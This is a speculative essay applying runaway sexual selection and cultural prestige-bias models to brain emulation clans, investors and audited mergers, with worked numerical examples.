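If software took each part of a child's brain at random from either of two emulations, the child could get a taste from one parent and the matching trait from the other. Much would depend on the size of the parts. If one language module held both a way of speaking and the taste for it, a child would get both from the same parent, and a parent's choice of mate would not create a new link between taste and trait. An existing link would survive, though, and there might be one from the start, because many people like speech that sounds like their own.

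Deliberate design would weaken the link. Engineers who assemble a mind from tested parts have no reason to include a taste for lilting voices unless it improves the test results. They might still include it by accident if it is part of the same module as a skill they want. The third condition is therefore easiest to meet early on, while engineers can mix brains but can't predict the result.

Tastes learned from experience could replace the inherited link. In *Runaway sexual selection without genetic correlations*, the biologists Nathan Bailey and Allen Moore give the example of a field cricket in which a mutation has silenced the males of some populations. Females that have heard attractive songs become choosier. Let Ψ be the amount by which a taste rises when the average trait rises by one unit. Each lengthening of the tail then strengthens the taste by Ψ times as much, and in the simplified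 version of Lande's model a runaway needs

*B*/*G* + Ψ > 1/*w*

With *w* = 10 and *B* = 0.05, tails settle at 10 if Ψ is zero and run away if Ψ is above 0.05. Bailey and Moore let Ψ range from −1 to 1 and report that effects of this kind measured in animals are typically strong. Emulations might be especially prone to such feedback because their copies inherit the effects of experience. A young cricket has to hear songs herself before they can shape her preference, but a copy of an emulation starts with a preference already strengthened by the original's years among others with the fashionable trait.

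### What a display costs

The model represents competition among emulations with *w*, the tolerance of natural selection. The table shows results from repeating the earlier run with the stronger link (*G* = 1, *B* = 0.2, a starting taste of 0.5) for several values of *w*. One unit of the trait is a typical inherited difference between individuals, and an individual one unit from the ideal loses a share 1 − e^(−1/(2*w*)) of her offspring.

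| *w* | Offspring lost at one unit from the ideal | What happens to the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | Stops at about 0.6 |
| 2 | 22% | Stops at about 1.7 |
| 4 | 12% | Stops at 10 |
| 10 | 5% | Runs away, reaching 650 after 100 generations |

With *w* = 1, the trait gets most of the way to 0.6 within five generations and then stays there. A stronger inherited link couldn't cause a runaway, because *B* can't be larger than the square root of *G* × *H*, where *H* is the variance in taste. With the earlier value of *H* = 0.1, that limit is 0.32, and a runaway at *w* = 1 would need *B* above 1. Learned tastes could make up the difference only if Ψ were above 0.8, close to the maximum that Bailey and Moore allow.

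Which row fits emulations depends on how much they earn. Suppose one unit of display costs an extra 0.50 a day in computing. An emulation who costs 10 a day to run and earns 11 has 1 a day to spend on copies, so the display halves her rate of copying. If she earns 12, it cuts the rate by a quarter, and if she earns 60, like the lawyers whose clan limits its numbers, by 1%. These losses correspond roughly to *w* = 0.7, 1.7 and 50. Competition at the subsistence wage would therefore stop a runaway almost at once, but among the well-paid lawyers a link as weak as *B* = 0.03 would be enough to start one.

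Hanson expects emulations to show off less than we do, because they are poorer and know one another better. But he also estimates that wages would fall to within about four times the cost of hardware. At the top of that range, a worker earns 40 a day and spends 10 on hardware. If she and not her lender keeps the other 30, the display costs less than 2% of what she could spend on copies, and a runaway is possible again. Clans could also share the expense. Hanson thinks they would pay for a young member to do something impressive that many older copies could then boast about. If an expedition costs a million and a million copies boast of it, each copy's share is a single payment of 1. Poverty would therefore do much less to suppress displays that a clan buys once than displays that every copy has to keep paying for.

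Protection from competition would have the same effect as wealth. Bostrom's subsidy for minds that keep their human pleasures would make those pleasures affordable, which raises *w* in the model. Populations sheltered by a government or a rich clan would be the most likely to develop strange ornaments.

### Clans with a fashionable accent

Suppose that several hundred clans in a prosperous city exchange language modules when they make new minds, and that many of them like a singing lilt. Hanson expects emulations to impress one another with clever speech more than fast speech, because anyone can buy speed. By the same reasoning, a lilt isn't evidence of the speaker's ability, since anyone with the right module can have one. But Fisher's runaway process doesn't require the preferred trait to indicate ability.

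All four conditions could hold here. The new minds have several parents, clans choose partners partly by how they sound, and modules mix at random. The lilt takes no extra hardware and only slightly annoys clients, so suppose that *w* is 40 and a speaker one unit from plain speech loses about 1% of her copies. Even the weaker link of *B* = 0.05 would then be enough, and the pressure for a stronger lilt would double about every 56 rounds of mixing.

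A lilt that begins as a harmless fashion would eventually reduce a clan's numbers. After 18 rounds of the model, the average clan speaks with a lilt of about 5 units and has about 27% fewer copies than it would if it spoke plainly. This makes little difference within the city, because everybody lilts and a clan that stopped would lose partners. But clients could take their business to another city where nobody cares about lilts. The clans' wealth is therefore enough to let the runaway start, but the runaway lasts only as long as something protects the whole city from outside competition.

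If speech came in only two kinds, lilting and plain, a fashion for one of them would end once everyone spoke that way. *Conformity in mate choice* describes this process in animals that learn whom to prefer by watching others choose. A trait that was neutral at first spreads faster and faster within a local population until the other type disappears there, and the learned preference then has no effect. The process resumes if outsiders with the lost trait arrive. A city might therefore go through a short burst of selection for lilts, followed by a long period in which everyone has one.

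### Investors who follow fashion

Hanson's investors decide who gets copied by deciding whom to lend to. Suppose they prefer lawyers who speak with great confidence. Confident lawyers then get more loans and make more copies, so confidence spreads. The investors' taste doesn't spread, because a lawyer's copies inherit her confidence but not her lender's opinions. In the model, *B* is zero, so the taste stays where it started, and confidence stops rising when losses from overconfident work balance the extra loans. With a taste of 0.5, confidence stops rising at 5 if *w* is 10, and at 0.5 if *w* is 1.

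The link returns if the people who choose also pass on their taste. Confident lawyers might grow rich, become lenders themselves and favour people like themselves. The taste could also spread through wealth, since an investor who backs confident lawyers early makes money when other investors copy her, and she can then back more of them. That lasts only while new money keeps arriving, because clients' payments must eventually repay the loans, and clients pay for contracts rather than confidence.

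The taste would most likely spread by imitation. *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (Boyd and Richerson, 1985) develops a theory of culture that includes a runaway of this kind. People often can't tell which habit made somebody successful, so they choose whom to learn from by some visible sign and then copy much else about that person. Suppose young investors learn from whoever has the most confident lawyers on her books. They copy her loans and also her belief that investors should look for confidence. The next beginners then use the same sign to choose whom to learn from. Taste and trait now pass together from one mind to another, as they do from parent birds to chicks, but without reproduction.

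Hanson's Overcoming Bias post *Hail Richerson & Boyd* quotes a later book in which Richerson and Boyd compare runaway prestige to the peacock's tail. They also describe an experiment in which people who heard an expert's opinion on student activism moved towards it as readily when the expert's field was the Ming dynasty as when it was activism. An investor who succeeded in shipping might therefore influence which lawyers are in fashion. Boyd and Richerson attribute part of the fall in human fertility to prestige, because people imitate successful professionals, who tend to have delayed having children. By analogy, a reluctance to be copied could become fashionable and spread among emulations by imitation, even as the clans that began it shrank.

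Fashions that spread by imitation also tend to end. Acerbi, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2012), in *The Logic of Fashion Cycles*, found that fads arise in simple models once people copy one another's preferences as well as their habits. In their simulations, most habits attracted a few people for a short time, and those that became popular fastest also went out of fashion fastest.

Nakahashi (2017), in *Cultural sexual selection in monogamous human populations*, worked out when imitation should produce extremes. In his model everyone sees which displays won a partner and which didn't, and forms an ideal from the two averages:

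ideal = *b* × (average of the successful) + (1 − *b*) × (average of the unsuccessful)

If successful lawyers average 6 on some scale of confidence and unsuccessful ones 4, *b* = 0.9 gives an ideal of 5.8, below the successful average. With *b* = 1.4 the ideal is 6.8, above that average, because the investor wants to stay well away from the failures. Nakahashi found that ordinary imitation, in which everybody's ideal lies between the overall average and the average of the successful, always leads back to the plain trait, but a strong enough dislike of the unsuccessful makes the trait run away. For one set of values that he plots, with three choosers for every displayer, his formula puts the threshold at about *b* = 1.35.

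Investors may well go past that point. Nakahashi notes that people tend to give bad news more weight than good. A lender who has lost money on a hesitant lawyer, for example, may avoid anyone who hesitates. Nakahashi also found that the trait can swing back and forth in growing cycles when choosers deliberately choose what is unpopular to avoid competition, as some investors do. As in Lande's model, weaker limits on changing the trait make extremes more likely.

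Still, bad choices hurt investors in a way they don't hurt peahens. A lender who overpays for confidence will earn less than one who looks at results, and her share of the money available for lending will shrink. If wages are close to subsistence, a lawyer copied for her manner may never repay her loan. Fashion could have a lasting effect on which emulations exist only if investors were slow to learn the results or rich enough to ignore their losses.

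### Audited mergers

In the third case, nobody combines minds without an audit. Ann and Ben could each send a short-lived copy into what Hanson calls a safe, a sealed program that outputs only a single yes or no. Inside, the copies could read Ann's and Ben's full records and work histories. Ann and Ben would not learn each other's secrets, but each would know whether their own well-informed copy approved of the match.

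If clans chose partners by audit alone, taste would have no influence and existing ornaments would fade. With *w* = 10 they would lose 5% of their size each round and halve in about 14. But the audit may approve several candidates, and Ann can then pick whichever voice she likes best without giving anything up. Suppose the audit settles 90% of the choice and taste the other 10%. The pressure from taste falls to a tenth, and the threshold becomes

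*B*/*G* > 10/*w*

With *B* = 0.2, a runaway now requires *w* to be above 50 rather than above 5. Audits would therefore make runaways much rarer but would not prevent them among emulations rich enough that display costs them almost nothing.

An audit score could also become an ornament. If every clan wants partners with high scores, parents will want children who score well, whether or not the score still reflects good work. The children would inherit both a talent for the test and their parents' habit of choosing partners by it, which would restore Fisher's link. Clients would limit this by refusing to pay for bad work, though the limit would be weakest for qualities they can't easily check, such as loyalty.

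### Arbitrary traits without a runaway

Emulations could end up with arbitrary tastes and manners even if nothing ran away, because drift along Lande's line of resting points can happen without a strong link or a feedback. Harsh competition would restrict this drift too. With *w* = 1 and *B* = 0.2, the accident that lengthened tails by 2 units in the earlier stable example would lengthen them by only 0.125.

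Bulk copying would leave even more to chance. If a thousand clans supply most of the workers, billions of emulations will carry only about a thousand sets of inherited tastes, apart from any the copies have acquired since. If the first few dozen people scanned fill most jobs, the tastes they happened to have will become normal.

Luck would matter more if investors watched one another. Nakata, Masumi and Toya (2024), in *Formalising prestige bias*, point out that when prestige consists of other people's attention, each new follower attracts more. Egozi and Ram (2024), in *Prestige bias in cultural evolutionary dynamics*, modelled people choosing in turn whom to copy. They found that copying the successful works like natural selection, while copying those whom others have already copied works like drift.

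Their model also applies to investors choosing between two equally good lawyers, Ben and Dan. Suppose the investors choose one at a time and give each earlier investor's choice as much weight as a lawyer's own quality. The first investor picks either lawyer with equal probability. If she picks Ben, the second picks him with probability 2/3, and if both pick Ben, the third does so with probability 3/4. After many investors have chosen, Ben's share of the money is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, so there is a 20% chance that one of the two lawyers has more than 90% of it. A thousand investors who each judged for themselves would almost always split close to evenly. If Ben speaks with a lilt and Dan doesn't, a lilt could become common among lawyers even though no investor cared about it.

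Some accidents of this kind might be permanent. Hanson expects many features of how minds talk to each other to become fixed as interface standards. If most language modules came from people with a lilt, other modules might come to rely on it. A clan that preferred plain speech would then have to give up exchanges with everyone else to keep it.
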